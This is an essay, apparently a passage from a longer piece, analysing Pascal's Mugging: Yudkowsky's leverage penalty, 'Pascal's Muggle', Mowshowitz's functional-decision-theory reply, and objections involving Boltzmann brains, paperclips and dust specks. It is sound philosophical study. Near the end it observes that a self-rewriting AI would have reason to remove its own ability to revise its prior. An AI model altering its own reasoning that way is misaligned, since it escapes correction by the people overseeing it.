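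### A candidate prior for an AI

Yudkowsky wanted a prior that somebody could eventually build into a self-improving AI, and he presented the combined penalty as his best idea so far. He saw no good alternative to some kind of leverage penalty, because the sums would not converge without one, and he thought Hanson's rationale was by far the best he had heard. He also called the proposal "both recent and weak even by my standards" and thought somebody might find holes in it within an hour.

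Yudkowsky at first labelled the problem "semi-open". A commenter objected that even if the proposal was correct and nobody could find a flaw in it, researchers would still need arguments strong enough to justify putting it into an AI, which they did not have. Yudkowsky agreed and changed the label to "wide-open".

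## Pascal's Muggle: what evidence does to a penalised probability

An agent with the combined prior can ignore a stranger who only talks. *Pascal's Muggle* takes its title from the trouble that starts when the stranger offers proof. (In the Harry Potter novels, Muggles are people without magic, and they are good at not noticing any.)

### The mugger opens the sky

In Yudkowsky's scene, the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives. The agent replies that it has about a one in a googolplex chance of being in a position to do so much good, and keeps its five dollars. The stranger's shabby clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them, and a gap edged with blue fire tears open overhead. The agent sees a giant image of the stranger at a keyboard through the gap. People in the next street scream, so they apparently see it too.

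The agent still refuses. The stranger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, or to let the agent examine the program that runs the simulated universes. The agent says none of this would be enough, and the stranger vanishes.

The agent accepts what it sees, and is even willing to believe that it has met a Matrix Lord, but it refuses to believe that its five dollars will save a googolplex people. Raising a probability of one in a googolplex to even odds takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. The agent has no way to take in that many, so its prior might as well be zero, even though it is above zero. Later in the story, the agent rejects a well-supported theory of physics for the same reason.

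### How much evidence a person can receive

Yudkowsky estimates that the evidence a person could receive in a lifetime has a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10^26) to 1, and he considers even that limit absurdly generous. He assumes that the brain takes in a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, and that each bit has at least a one in a trillion chance of being wrong.

These assumptions lead to a smaller number. A century has about 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, so the brain receives about 3.16 × 10^15 bits. A bit is most informative if it is almost certain to be 1 when the hypothesis is true, and can be 1 only by error when the hypothesis is false. Its likelihood ratio is then about 10^12. If every bit is that informative and the errors are independent, the ratios multiply to

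(10^12)^(3.16 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(3.8 × 10^16).

The exponent is about 2.6 billion times smaller than Yudkowsky's 10^26. His figure is still a valid upper limit, and the difference doesn't matter for a googolplex, whose exponent is 10^100. Even at this impossible rate, the agent would have to watch the sky for about 3 × 10^85 years.

The ceiling is still high enough for some very large numbers, but not for 3↑↑5. The number 3↑↑4 has about 3.6 trillion digits, so offsetting a prior of 1/3↑↑4 would take about 300 billion perfect bits, which would arrive in three and a half days.

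In practice the ceiling must be far lower, because errors of perception are not independent. Someone who is dreaming or drugged can misperceive the robes, the fire and the screams together. If a delusion has a one in a trillion chance of reproducing the whole scene, the scene's likelihood ratio cannot exceed a trillion, or about forty bits. Yudkowsky expects Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance out of random matter, to dominate the calculation well before the evidence reaches his limit.

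The size of the mugger's world makes this worse, because a larger population contains more people who hallucinate such a scene but no more real deciders. The number of false officials in the lottery grows in the same way. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent can believe in its leverage only if it thinks its experiences are at least as rare as that leverage.

One commenter objected that a bit of sensory data can carry more than a bit of evidence. Probability theory allows an agent to assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to seeing blue fire in the sky, and one glimpse would then convince it. That is true, but as others replied, such an agent would have to trust its eyes far more than anyone has reason to, and it could not cope with an optical illusion.

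Another commenter proposed leaving delusions out of the calculation, since someone who is only dreaming doesn't really lose five dollars. But people recover from delusions, and what they do while deluded matters. A further comment pointed out that the voice from the sky might demand all their savings or order them to kill someone.

### Paying without believing

So far the agent has considered only the probability, which stays tiny whatever the mugger does. Yudkowsky noticed late in his thinking about the problem that the agent's assessment changes once it multiplies that probability by the payoff.

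Suppose that the mugger promises to save N = 3↑↑↑3 people, and that the agent starts with a probability of 1/N. Then the sky opens. When the agent woke up that morning, it would have given less than a one in a billion chance to seeing such a thing, so Yudkowsky takes the likelihood ratio to be at least a billion. The new probability is about 10^9/N, and the expected benefit of paying is

(10^9/N) × N = 10^9 lives.

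In the revised scene, the agent tells the mugger that the chance he is telling the truth is too small for God to find with an electron microscope, and gives him the five dollars.

N cancels, as it did before there was any evidence. The agent would value the deal at a billion lives even if the mugger had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 people, but at only a million if the evidence had been a thousand times weaker. It still cannot be convinced of a large impact, but evidence now affects what it does.

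Yudkowsky thought this was less stupid than refusing, but a bit too clever. It made him nervous that the agent pays while claiming a probability of about 10^9/3↑↑↑3 that the money will do any good. In the agent's place, he would rather conclude that his original prior had been wrong.

His unease seems justified. People often insure against events they don't expect, such as house fires, but some of them do have fires. An agent that met this mugger every second for the lifetime of the universe could still expect never to save anyone. The leverage penalty limits how much such a chance is worth, but the agent is still acting on a tiny probability of a huge payoff, which is what seemed wrong with paying the mugger.

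One commenter suggested a more ordinary reason to pay. Someone who can open the sky may be lying about 3↑↑↑3 lives but still be able to save a billion. The leverage penalty for a billion lives is only about one in a billion, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion would raise that to roughly even odds. The agent could then pay because the money might well do some good. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes people who promise more than they can deliver tend to deliver something smaller.

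### Could an illusionist do it?

An event can be very surprising without being strong evidence for the mugger's claim. Yudkowsky gets a likelihood ratio of a billion from the one in a billion chance the agent gave to seeing the sky open. This assumes that an honest Matrix Lord would almost certainly put on this display. If only one honest Lord in a thousand would, the ratio is a million.

The other possible explanations matter more. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook, discusses an experiment on extrasensory perception. A researcher who compares only telepathy and chance finds that the probability of telepathy begins with over a hundred nines after the decimal point, and is dismayed when others still don't believe in it. Jaynes replies that the calculation is naive because it leaves out every other hypothesis.

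Suppose the results are 10^120 times more probable if the subject is telepathic than if she is guessing. That practically rules out guessing. But cheating would explain the results just as well, so if cheating was a trillion times more probable than telepathy before the experiment, it still is afterwards. Similarly, when the sky appears to open, something unusual must be happening, but it could be a projector or a drug.

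A short calculation shows how much this matters. The prior is again q/N, where q is the probability of the mugger's story before the leverage penalty. Let t be the probability that the agent would see the same display because of a trick or a delusion. If an honest Lord would be sure to put on the display, and honest Lords are rare enough to have little effect on its overall probability, then paying is worth about

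(q/N) × (1/t) × N = q/t lives.

The pure leverage penalty amounts to setting q at 1. The mugger then gains nothing by naming larger numbers, but he can still gain by showing the agent something rarer. An illusionist with a trick that people see on one day in a million could make the deal worth a million lives, and could ask for the agent's house instead of five dollars.

The complexity penalty closes this loophole, but it also undoes the repair. If the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, q is about 10^−301. With t at one in a billion, paying is worth about 10^−292 of a life, so an agent with Yudkowsky's combined prior still refuses to pay when the sky burns. It would need much better evidence. A long series of demonstrations it could check, such as planets moving to positions announced in advance, might be enough, because a projector or a dream is unlikely to produce one.

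A less severe prior gives a more reasonable result. Suppose that five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, that q is one in a trillion and that t is one in a billion. The agent is then indifferent. If illusionists learn the trick and t rises to one in a million, the mugger's offer is worth only a millionth of a life, and the agent refuses to pay. Whether a mugger can exploit the repair therefore depends on whether the agent realistically estimates how often people perform such tricks.

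A commenter on the essay asked why an AI that expects miracles to be hallucinations would not commit itself to treating every miracle as one. An agent that sticks to its prior has no reason to make that commitment. Before the miracle, a policy of paying is worth q lives and costs five dollars with probability t. Afterwards, paying is worth q/t lives and costs five dollars for certain. Both the benefit and the cost have grown by a factor of 1/t, so the agent makes the same decision before and after. The objection is stronger against an agent that would throw out its prior after seeing a miracle.

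Moving the planets would also show only that the mugger is powerful. One commenter argued that anyone who would let so many people die over five dollars is probably cruel enough to break the bargain, or to do the opposite of what he promised. Another, writing as a Matrix Lord, asked what would hold his friend the mugger to the deal. No trusted third party controls the button, nobody stronger can punish him for cheating, and he has no future business to lose.

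Without a leverage penalty, any slight imbalance between the chance that paying helps and the chance that it harms would dominate the decision. With the penalty, each possibility contributes a limited amount. If the story in which paying helps has probability q and an equally large story in which paying harms has probability r, paying is worth about (q − r)/t lives. The agent only needs to judge which story is more likely. If it thinks paying is at least as likely to harm as to help, it can keep its money.

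### Mowshowitz's reply

In December 2017 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay with *Pascal's Muggle Pays*. He would refuse the stranger at first but pay once the sky opened, and he is sure his readers would do the same. But he does not think a leverage penalty explains this. Even before the sky opens, he thinks the chance that the stranger is a Matrix Lord is far above five in a googolplex, so by the usual arithmetic he should already pay. After it opens, he would still think he was probably dreaming, hypnotised or mad.

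Mowshowitz argues that opening the sky changes who can profit from a lie. Anyone can claim to be a Matrix Lord, and if people paid for the claim alone, more strangers would make it. Opening the sky costs far more than five dollars, and someone who can do it has easier ways to get money, so paying at that point doesn't encourage imitators. A Lord might still lie, perhaps to win a bet with another Lord, but Mowshowitz thinks it would be crazy to be 99.999999999% sure that the offer isn't real. He adds that seeing the sky open is itself worth five dollars.

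Mowshowitz's argument relies on functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses the best output for its whole decision procedure, including the effects of other people predicting that output. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the single act will cause. Mowshowitz points out that muggers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over their wallets to someone with a gun. If people also did so for someone with a banana, muggers would carry bananas. Similarly, a person who refuses to pay for unsupported talk about 3↑↑↑3 lives makes such talk less common.

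He regards the leverage penalty as a crude hack that changes the agent's probabilities when the fault lies in how the agent decides. He would replace it with two rules. The first is to avoid rewarding people for naming larger numbers. If a calculation that anyone can check shows that a project will save 20,000 birds instead of 2,000, people should care much more about it, but not if a pamphlet designer made up the number. The second is to apply Bayes' rule properly, since apparent opportunities for enormous influence usually turn out to be something else. An agent that does this will discount large claims heavily, but should still be more excited by a larger impact than a smaller one.

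Mowshowitz also suggested that evolution may have protected people from such muggings by making them insensitive to scale. A reader doubted this, because donors already give less for two or eight children than for one, and our ancestors can't have faced many muggers who used astronomical numbers. Mowshowitz replied that a general defence might well take effect at numbers as small as two.

The account of incentives is convincing for ordinary people, but it is much less clear that it can replace the leverage penalty. Suppose that a policy of paying every such stranger would kill everyone on Earth, and that one stranger in 10^20 honestly offers a googolplex lives. The policy would still save about 10^(10^100 − 20) lives in expectation, and subtracting the eight billion lost would barely change that number. A commenter raised essentially this objection.

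Mowshowitz argued that his decision procedure also operates in the other simulated worlds, and perhaps among the Matrix Lords, so a bad policy could do damage on the scale the mugger claims. If the Lords' ancestors had spent their time deceiving one another with stories like the mugger's, they might never have built the simulations. He also said that before any mugger appears, he gives genuine offers made without evidence too little probability to affect his policy. When somebody makes such an offer, he raises the probability enormously but keeps the same policy, and he excuses this inconsistency by pointing to his limited computing power. He granted that careful use of Bayes' rule often produces something very like a leverage penalty.

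The first answer would work only if the damage grew as fast as the number of lives offered, and he gives no reason to expect that. The others bring back the extremely small probabilities he had set out to avoid. He mentions that he could also avoid the problem with risk aversion or a bounded utility function, but he wanted an answer that needs neither.

His test is more useful against the illusionist because it compares the display's cost with what it could earn. Suppose a projector that can fake a hole in the sky costs a million dollars. Using it to get five dollars from one person would lose money, but it would pay for itself once 200,000 people had each handed over five dollars, and a hole in the sky above a large city would have an audience of millions.

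## Whether any honest probability can be that low

An agent that hands over five dollars without believing the mugger must still assign a prior probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 to saving 3↑↑↑3 people. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger also challenges that probability directly. He asks whether anyone with an error-prone brain can be so sure of anything, then tries to show that the agent isn't that sure.

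### The calibration objection

People are well calibrated if the claims they consider 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. By that standard, someone who gives claims a probability of one in a million should be able to reject a million such claims and be wrong about once. The mugger asks Yudkowsky whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong once on average, and Yudkowsky admits he couldn't. A person who had made one statement a second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10^17, so no track record could support such confidence.

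He keeps his five dollars anyway. If he makes enough statements, he will certainly be wrong about something, but he cannot raise the probability of every hypothesis for that reason, because the total would then exceed 1. A hundred coin flips can come out in about 1.27 × 10^30 ways. If you gave every sequence at least one chance in a trillion because you make mistakes at least that often, the probabilities would add up to more than 10^18. Each sequence must have a probability of about 10^−30, even though nobody has tested their calibration on 10^30 statements.

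This is a good answer to the general objection, but the mugger's claim is more like a hundred heads in a row than an arbitrary sequence of flips. A fair coin produces a hundred heads with a probability of about 10^−30, but if one coin in a billion has two heads, the chance of seeing that sequence is about one in a billion. Few hypotheses have short descriptions, so those that do can each have a minimum probability without pushing the total above 1. The complexity penalty sets such a minimum, at 2^−1000 for a hypothesis of 1,000 bits. Yudkowsky seems to see the difficulty, since he says that a hypothesis must meet some condition before he needs to worry about being overconfident in rejecting it, but the mugger interrupts by opening the sky before Yudkowsky can state the condition.

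The case for 1/3↑↑↑3 therefore depends on the leverage argument, and the agent could be overconfident about that too. One commenter on the essay asked whether an argument that yields almost infinite certainty, given its assumptions, leaves us almost infinitely certain of the assumptions. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that the leverage penalty is correct, and that without it you would give the mugger's story a probability of 2^−1000. Your overall probability is at least 0.001 × 2^−1000, or about 10^−304. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑3 lives still gives about 3↑↑↑3 lives, so paying the mugger still has the higher expected value.

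Another commenter pointed out that a lifetime of sensory data is too little to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, but also too little to justify such extreme confidence about how causes and effects fit together. A defender can reply that the penalty comes from counting deciders, not from observation. But the agent must also be certain that the population of deciders is finite and that it should reason as a random member of it, and counting can't establish either.

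In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives a practical reason for assigning so low a probability. He isn't paying the mugger, so he must be acting as if the probability were about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less, and he sees no other way to make his expected utilities converge. This is a reason to want a low probability, but it isn't a reason to think the mugger's claim is false.

Yudkowsky had criticised this kind of reasoning in an earlier essay, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. Before anyone had built a nuclear reactor, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a fission chain reaction a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky knows of no physical reason for a figure that low. He suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said one per cent,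 or one in ten thousand, or whatever figure let him dismiss the possibility. A probability of 1/N is always small enough to let the agent dismiss the mugger, so it needs support that has nothing to do with the five dollars. Hanson's reasoning provides some, but hardly enough for odds of 3↑↑↑3 to one.

### The argument from imagined evidence

In the other argument, the mugger infers the agent's current odds from how the agent would react to proof. Suppose a friend says that a coin has two heads, and you know that ten heads in a row would bring you to even odds. Ten heads are 1,024 times more probable with a two-headed coin than with a fair one, so your odds before any flips must be 1 to 1,024. If you had started at one in a billion, ten heads would have brought you only to about one in a million.

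If some evidence would bring you to even odds or better, and its likelihood ratio is at most R, your present odds cannot be lower than 1/R. This holds even if nobody ever produces the evidence, as long as you would respond to it in this way.

In the dialogue, the mugger gets Yudkowsky to imagine the sky opening. The imaginary Yudkowsky says he will have to rethink a lot of things and pays the five dollars. The mugger then points out that no experience could have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), a ceiling Yudkowsky had set himself. By what the mugger calls "the method of imaginary updates", if seeing the sky open would persuade Yudkowsky, he must already give the story a probability of at least about 10^−(10^26). Multiplying that probability by 3↑↑↑3 lives makes the offer irresistible.

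The conclusion holds even if the open sky would not fully persuade you. If it would raise your probability only to one in a million, the bound is a million times lower, which changes the exponent from 10^26 to 10^26 + 6. The bound is higher if weaker evidence would persuade you. For example, if evidence favoring the mugger's claim by a billion to one would bring you to even odds, you must already think the claim has about a one in a billion chance of being true.

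### A brain that formed by chance

A 2018 version of the argument tries to estimate the probability of the alternative explanation. A mugger asks for five dollars to save 10^(10^(10^10)) lives in another dimension. He pulls you through a portal, you spend several days helping him, and everything happens as he said it would. You would presumably conclude that he was more likely to have been telling the truth than you were to have imagined it all.

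For the most extreme case of imagining it all, this version uses a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance. Let T be the hypothesis that the mugger is telling the truth, B the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain in a universe with the physics we know, and E the adventure. If you would believe T over B after the adventure, then by Bayes' theorem

P(E given T) × P(T) > P(E given B) × P(B).

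P(E given T) is at most 1, so

P(T) > P(E given B) × P(B).

The adventure contains about 10^12 bits of information, which at a megabit per second would take about twelve days to receive. A random brain would have exactly those experiences with a probability of about 2^−(10^12). The argument puts P(B) at e^−(10^66), the chance that a given lump of matter happens to form a brain in exactly your state. Multiplying the two gives

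P(T) > 2^−(10^12) × e^−(10^66) ≈ 10^−(4.3 × 10^65).

That is absurdly small, but the number of lives is so large that dividing it by 10^(4.3 × 10^65) makes no noticeable difference.

The algebra is correct, but the inputs are rough. Almost all of the improbability comes from the figure for P(B), and the 2^−(10^12) adds very little by comparison. That figure measures the chance that one particular lump of matter becomes a brain like yours, but the calculation needs the chance that you are such a brain, which can be very different. Elga (2024) explains in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* that some theories cosmologists take seriously describe a universe so large that most of the entities in your subjective state are Boltzmann brains. It seems to follow that you should have significant confidence that you are one. If P(B) were even one in a thousand, the bound on P(T) would rise to about 2^−(10^12).

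A higher P(B) also makes it less obvious that you should believe the mugger after the adventure. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues for setting such brains aside because theories full of them are "cognitively unstable" and cannot be both true and justifiably believed. A Boltzmann brain's apparent memories of doing physics would be random, so they could not support the physics that predicts it. The 2018 argument does not depend on Boltzmann brains. For readers who are sure that they have hands and friends, it replaces the brain with a whole star system that forms by chance, at odds of perhaps e^−(10^100), and the lives on offer still outweigh the improbability. Dreams and drugs are far more common than either, and would give a much higher bound.

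A more serious problem is that the adventure could persuade you of the mugger's powers without persuading you of his number. Let T′ be the hypothesis that he has all the powers he displays but that your five dollars will save only a billion people. The adventure looks the same to you under T and T′, so it doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. An agent with a leverage penalty thinks T′ is more probable than T by a factor of about 10^(10^(10^10))/10^9 before the adventure, and still thinks so afterward. It can therefore be confident that the portal was real and that the mugger is wrong about the number. The argument sets a minimum for the probability of T only if the adventure would persuade you of the number too. An agent with a leverage penalty can't take the number on trust, though most people probably would from a man who had been right about everything else.

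### Ways to stay coherent

An agent can escape the argument by holding that nothing would persuade it, as Pascal's Muggle does. This position has some support, because a larger world contains more people who hallucinate. Even if each person had only a 10^−(4.3 × 10^65) chance of hallucinating the adventure, 10^(10^(10^10)) people would include vastly more hallucinators than people who really face the decision. An agent that accepts the counting argument behind the penalty should therefore expect to remain unpersuaded, and would be making a mistake if it were persuaded.

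However, the agent would also be wrong if it really did meet such a mugger, and it could never find out. The Muggle's rule therefore looks bad by the test in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, where Yudkowsky rejects any rule of reasoning that would ruin the planet if the world did contain a high-impact situation.

Probability theory also allows the agent to be open to persuasion if it considers the persuasive evidence itself almost impossible. If E would bring H to at least even odds, then P(E) can be at most 2 × P(H), because

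P(H given E) = P(H and E)/P(E) ≤ P(H)/P(E).

If an agent gives the mugger's story a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3, it must give a probability of at most 2/3↑↑↑3 to any experience that would raise the story's probability to 1/2 or more.

It is hard to see how anyone could honestly be so sure of not seeing something. Suppose the agent allows a one in a trillion chance that its senses are producing pure noise. Noise produces any particular sequence of n bits with probability 2^−n, so the agent must give every possible n-bit experience a probability of at least 2^−n divided by a trillion. For an experience of 10^12 bits, that minimum is about 2^−(10^12 + 40), which is vastly larger than 2/3↑↑↑3. To go lower, the agent would have to be practically certain that its senses never fail.

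The agent could not have learned this certainty from experience either. One reader of the essay observed that even after an immense run of ones, a rational agent would not give the next bit a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of being zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, gives a zero a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n ones in a row, so the agent would need to see about 3↑↑↑3 ones to reach a probability that low.

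An ideal reasoner, meaning one with unlimited computing power and perfectly consistent probabilities, could hold either position. It could also accept the mugger's lower bound, but it would then have to pay if its utilities are unbounded and it maximises expected utility.

### Revising the prior

Yudkowsky agrees that he would change his mind about the mugger's claim if the sky opened, but he refuses to change it now. He admits that this is logically incoherent and thinks that is acceptable because he has limited computing power.

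His example comes from mathematics. Someone who accepts a set of axioms doesn't automatically know everything that follows from them. She might give a theorem X a probability of 50%. Then somebody shows her a lemma Y that clearly seems to follow from the axioms, and X follows from Y. She now gives a probability of 90% to X and Y both being true. X must be at least as probable as X and Y together, so she raises X to perhaps 91%. She has learned more about what her axioms imply without learning any new fact about the world.

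Yudkowsky thinks a shocking observation can also expose a mistake about a prior. Suppose you gave a hypothesis a probability of 10^−100 and then saw evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10^10. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to 10^−90. But evidence that strong for a false hypothesis should turn up at most once in 10^10 opportunities, or about once in 27 million years at one opportunity a day. Yudkowsky would check whether the evidence was weaker than it seemed and whether he had been wrong to choose 10^−100. If he had put the odds against something at a quadrillion to one and then saw billion-to-one evidence for it, he might conclude that the quadrillion was a mistake. He likewise says Fermi should have gone back over his reasoning once chain reactions turned out to be possible.

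Sensible people suspect that an extreme prior was mistaken when they see strong evidence against it, but it is harder to justify keeping that prior after only imagining the evidence. Suppose that one in a thousand of your extreme priors is badly wrong, and that a corrected one would typically be about one in a thousand. The chance that the hypothesis is true and you misjudged it is then about one in a million, which is ten thousand times the chance of a 10^−10 coincidence, so you should suspect a mistake when the evidence arrives. But you could have done this calculation beforehand, and then you would have started at one in a million instead of 10^−100.

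Yudkowsky answers that the mugger has to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. The mathematical example partly supports him. Imagining that somebody has a brilliant lemma doesn't tell a mathematician what the lemma is, and if she believed every theorem for which she could imagine a proof, she would believe far too much. But she can still estimate how likely such a lemma is to turn up. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that one will, and that it would raise her probability for X to 90%, she should already give X at least 45%. In the same way, if Yudkowsky thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the sky will open, and would then give the mugger's story even odds, he should now give the story at least one chance in two billion. Limited computing power excuses him for not noticing this before the mugger pointed it out, but not afterwards.

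A bookmaker could exploit the inconsistency. While the sky is still closed, he buys a ticket from the agent for a penny. The ticket pays a dollar if the mugger's story is true, and the sale is cancelled if the sky stays shut. The agent is happy to sell, because under its present prior the story would almost certainly be false even if the sky opened. If the sky does open, the agent revises its prior, gives the story even odds and buys the ticket back for fifty cents, losing 49 cents whether or not the story is true. This hardly matters for a human being, because the sky is so unlikely to open. It seems reasonable to accept being slightly exploitable in that case in order to be able to learn from it.

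The problem is worse for an AI that can rewrite itself, which is the kind of agent Yudkowsky had in mind. Its present prior implies that an apparent miracle would almost certainly be a hallucination or a trick, and that revising the prior afterwards would be an error. The commenter who asked about treating every miracle as a hallucination saw that the AI therefore has a reason to remove its own ability to revise. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to reconsider both its prior and the apparent strength of the evidence whenever it met strong support for something it had thought almost impossible. He conceded that this part of the proposal was "formally a tad underspecified". The proposal gives no threshold for when to reconsider and no method for choosing the new prior. It also does not explain why an AI that foresaw the change should wait for a miracle before making it.

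## Offers the penalty misses, and the charge that it is ad hoc

Hanson's counting argument supports a probability of about 1/N without referring to the five dollars. If the mugger's story is true, the world contains N people who decide nothing, and the target could have been any of them. Because the argument depends on this large population, a mugger can try to name an enormous payoff that doesn't require one. Readers of *Pascal's Muggle* soon suggested several such payoffs, and some suspected that the penalty had been invented to get the right answer.

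### One very long life

One commenter imagined an ordinary-looking man who announces on television that he speaks for the beings who run our simulation. He says that when he shuts it down in a few months, everyone who has sent him five dollars will get a vast number of years of happiness, and everyone else will get as many years of pain. A viewer who considers only his own future is deciding for one person, so a penalty based on the number of people affected gives him no reason to divide the probability of the claim by the number of years.

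Yudkowsky answered by counting causal nodes instead of people. A life of 3↑↑↑3 years contains an enormous number of life-centuries, and physical events must produce every moment of thought in them. A decision that controls all those events is as rare among nodes as one that controls the same number of separate lives.

Another reader offered a version without the simulation. A madman claims to have an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship that runs on interstellar hydrogen, and says he has discovered that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. He threatens to tie you up in the ship for all that time unless you pay. His claims are far-fetched, but they don't obviously become less probable in proportion to the number of years.

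One reply was that such a ship would need a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 3↑↑↑3, which no amount of testing could establish. But the agent only needs to consider it possible that the ship never fails. If the agent gives that a probability of one in a trillion, it must give at least the same probability to the ship surviving n years, however large n is.

Another reply applied the counting argument to time. If the threat is real, almost all the years of life in the universe are still to come, and finding yourself at the beginning would be an extraordinary coincidence. Someone else doubted that this works for different stages of one person, because Yudkowsky in 2013 remembers being Yudkowsky in 2012 but not the other way round.

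That doubt seems justified. Suppose a drug might let people live for a million years. A fifty-year-old who treats the present as a random year of her life will reason that, if the drug works, only one in 20,000 of her years comes this early. She would therefore cut the odds that it works by a factor of more than 10,000 before seeing any trial results. But everyone who lives to a million is fifty at some point, and she would be fifty today whether or not the drug works, so her age does not seem to be evidence against it. Causal nodes cover the long life only if the agent reasons about its own future in this way.

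### Paperclips and coin flips

Clippy, a stock character in these discussions, is an AI that values only paperclips. One commenter disliked Hanson's solution because it seems to do nothing when a mugger offers Clippy 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips. The commenter argued that it should be incidental to the puzzle that the target and the beneficiaries are all people, so a solution cannot rely on it. The difficulty is the same as with the factory-farmed pigs, because Clippy could never have been a paperclip.

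The arithmetic of the node version still works for paperclips, because they are also made of causal nodes. But the agent must now find it surprising that it is a mind at all. In a world with one Clippy and N paperclips, only Clippy can ask what its position is, and the whole penalty comes from the coincidence of being that one object out of N + 1.

The same reasoning counts against any world that consists mostly of lifeless matter, including ours. Eight billion human brains contain very roughly 10^36 atoms, out of about 10^80 in the known universe. If atoms are the nodes, the chance that a random node belongs to a human brain is about 1 in 10^44. A universe made entirely of thinking matter would then be favored over ours by a factor of 10^44, which would take about 146 extra bits of complexity to offset. The reader who gave the combined prior a more exact form noticed this problem. Under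 that prior, an observer should expect to live in a universe packed with computing material that runs simulated observers, and should not assume that its surroundings are what they appear to be.

In another online discussion, a commenter tried to extend the penalty to paperclips by proposing a general law that any impact, on people or things, is improbable in proportion to its size. Someone replied that this was an entirely different argument. Hanson reasons from evidence about who the agent is, while the commenter simply asserted a low prior.

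The objection about coin flips is easier to answer. One writer thought Hanson's argument was too specific, because a coin flip should be just as unlikely as a person to decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. A reader replied that the population can include coins, since a random member of the set of all coins and people is very unlikely to control the fate of so many others. This seems right, and the node version covers coin flips directly because a coin flip is a node.

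If the coin alone decides, the target has no choice to make. But if five dollars buys a slightly weighted coin that raises the chance of rescue from 50% to 51%, the payment is worth 0.01 × N lives, assuming the story is true. The target is again in a rare position, because the payment influences a flip that determines whether N people are rescued. A prior of 1/N reduces the value of the offer to a hundredth of a life, even before the complexity penalty.

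### A dust speck in every simulation

A more troublesome offer spreads a tiny benefit over a long series of worlds. The Matrix Lord simulates human civilisation repeatedly, and in each run he approaches a few carefully chosen people. He offers, for five dollars, to keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex runs. Nearly everyone refuses, so googolplexes of people get dust in their eyes.

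Suppose that each run contains ten billion people and that the Lord approaches ten of them. If the story is true, one person in a billion gets the offer, which is a far larger fraction than one in a googolplex. If the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, the chance that it is true and that you are one of those people is about 10^−310. Multiplying that by a googolplex specks still gives about a googolplex.

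The count fails because it limits only *sole* responsibility for somebody's *fate*. A speck of dust doesn't decide anyone's fate, and an immense number of people earlier in the chain could have prevented each speck. The count can safely ignore shared influence in an election, where each voter usually has little effect, but here each person who refuses leaves the next with the power to prevent a googolplex specks. The commenter who proposed the case attributed the failure to the causal graph being a long chain.

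One way to resist is to evaluate the choice as a policy. Suppose all the offers in each run concern the same speck, and everyone the Lord approaches makes the same decision. If they all pay, ten payments spare one eye in each run, so each five dollars prevents a tenth of a speck. An agent that follows functional decision theory, as Mowshowitz does, can reason like this if the others decide the same way it does. An agent that considers only what its own payment will cause, and expects the others to refuse, still sees five dollars as preventing a googolplex specks, and the leverage penalty doesn't help it resist.

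### People who exist only if you pay

The mugger can also promise to create 3↑↑↑3 happy people instead of saving that many. This matters to an agent that thinks adding happy lives to the world is good. The commenter who devised the planet-wide lottery said this kind of offer could probably evade the penalty.

If the target refuses, the new people never exist and the population stays at eight billion. Given that the mugger is genuine, the agent then has a one in eight billion chance of being his target. With a story of 1,000 bits, the offer is worth about 10^−311 × 3↑↑↑3 lives, so the agent should pay. But if the agent intends to pay, a world with a genuine mugger will contain 3↑↑↑3 extra people. The agent's chance of being the target then falls to about 1/3↑↑↑3 and the value of the offer to 2^−1000 of a life, so the agent should refuse.

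So an agent that intends to refuse has an overwhelming reason to pay, and the reason disappears as soon as it intends to pay. A causal graph can avoid this by including a node for every possible person, marked as empty if nobody pays, so that the total is the same whatever the agent does. But the agent must then reason as if it could have been someone who never exists, and the self-sampling assumption covers only observers who exist.

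### A moment of enormous intensity

The hardest case for the penalty involves one person and one moment. A commenter asked what happens if the mugger offers a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. The offer adds no people or centuries of life for the penalty to count. In the other online discussion, one participant worked out how weak Hanson's argument becomes if the mugger threatens to make just one other person suffer that intensely. With only two people in the story, the chance of being the victim is a half, so the fact that you are not the victim is one bit of evidence against the mugger.

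Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think anyone could give him a pleasure that intense without a brain of 3↑↑↑3 atoms to feel it. He was more confident that *worthwhile* happiness of that intensity would need 3↑↑↑3 units of computation in the background. The commenter objected that atoms and computations are not people, and suggested dividing the prior by the number of bits the agent's action flips. Another reader pointed to the passage on causal nodes, and the commenter agreed that it answered the objection.

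A penalty on nodes meets the objection only if intensity can't grow faster than the amount of computation, but computers can represent very large numbers with few bits. A memory of 333 bits can hold any whole number up to a googol (10^100), and each further bit doubles the limit. If a mind's pleasure were as intense as the number in some part of its memory, one more bit could double the payoff while adding hardly any nodes. The penalty would divide a googol by a few hundred, or perhaps by the size of the whole brain, which would reduce the exponent only slightly.

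Most people would deny that writing a larger number into a machine makes it happier, and Yudkowsky's emphasis on worthwhile happiness suggests that he would too. But this is a view about what makes an experience good, and the structure of a causal graph can't show whether it is right. The penalty stops this offer only if there is also a limit on how much value each node can have.

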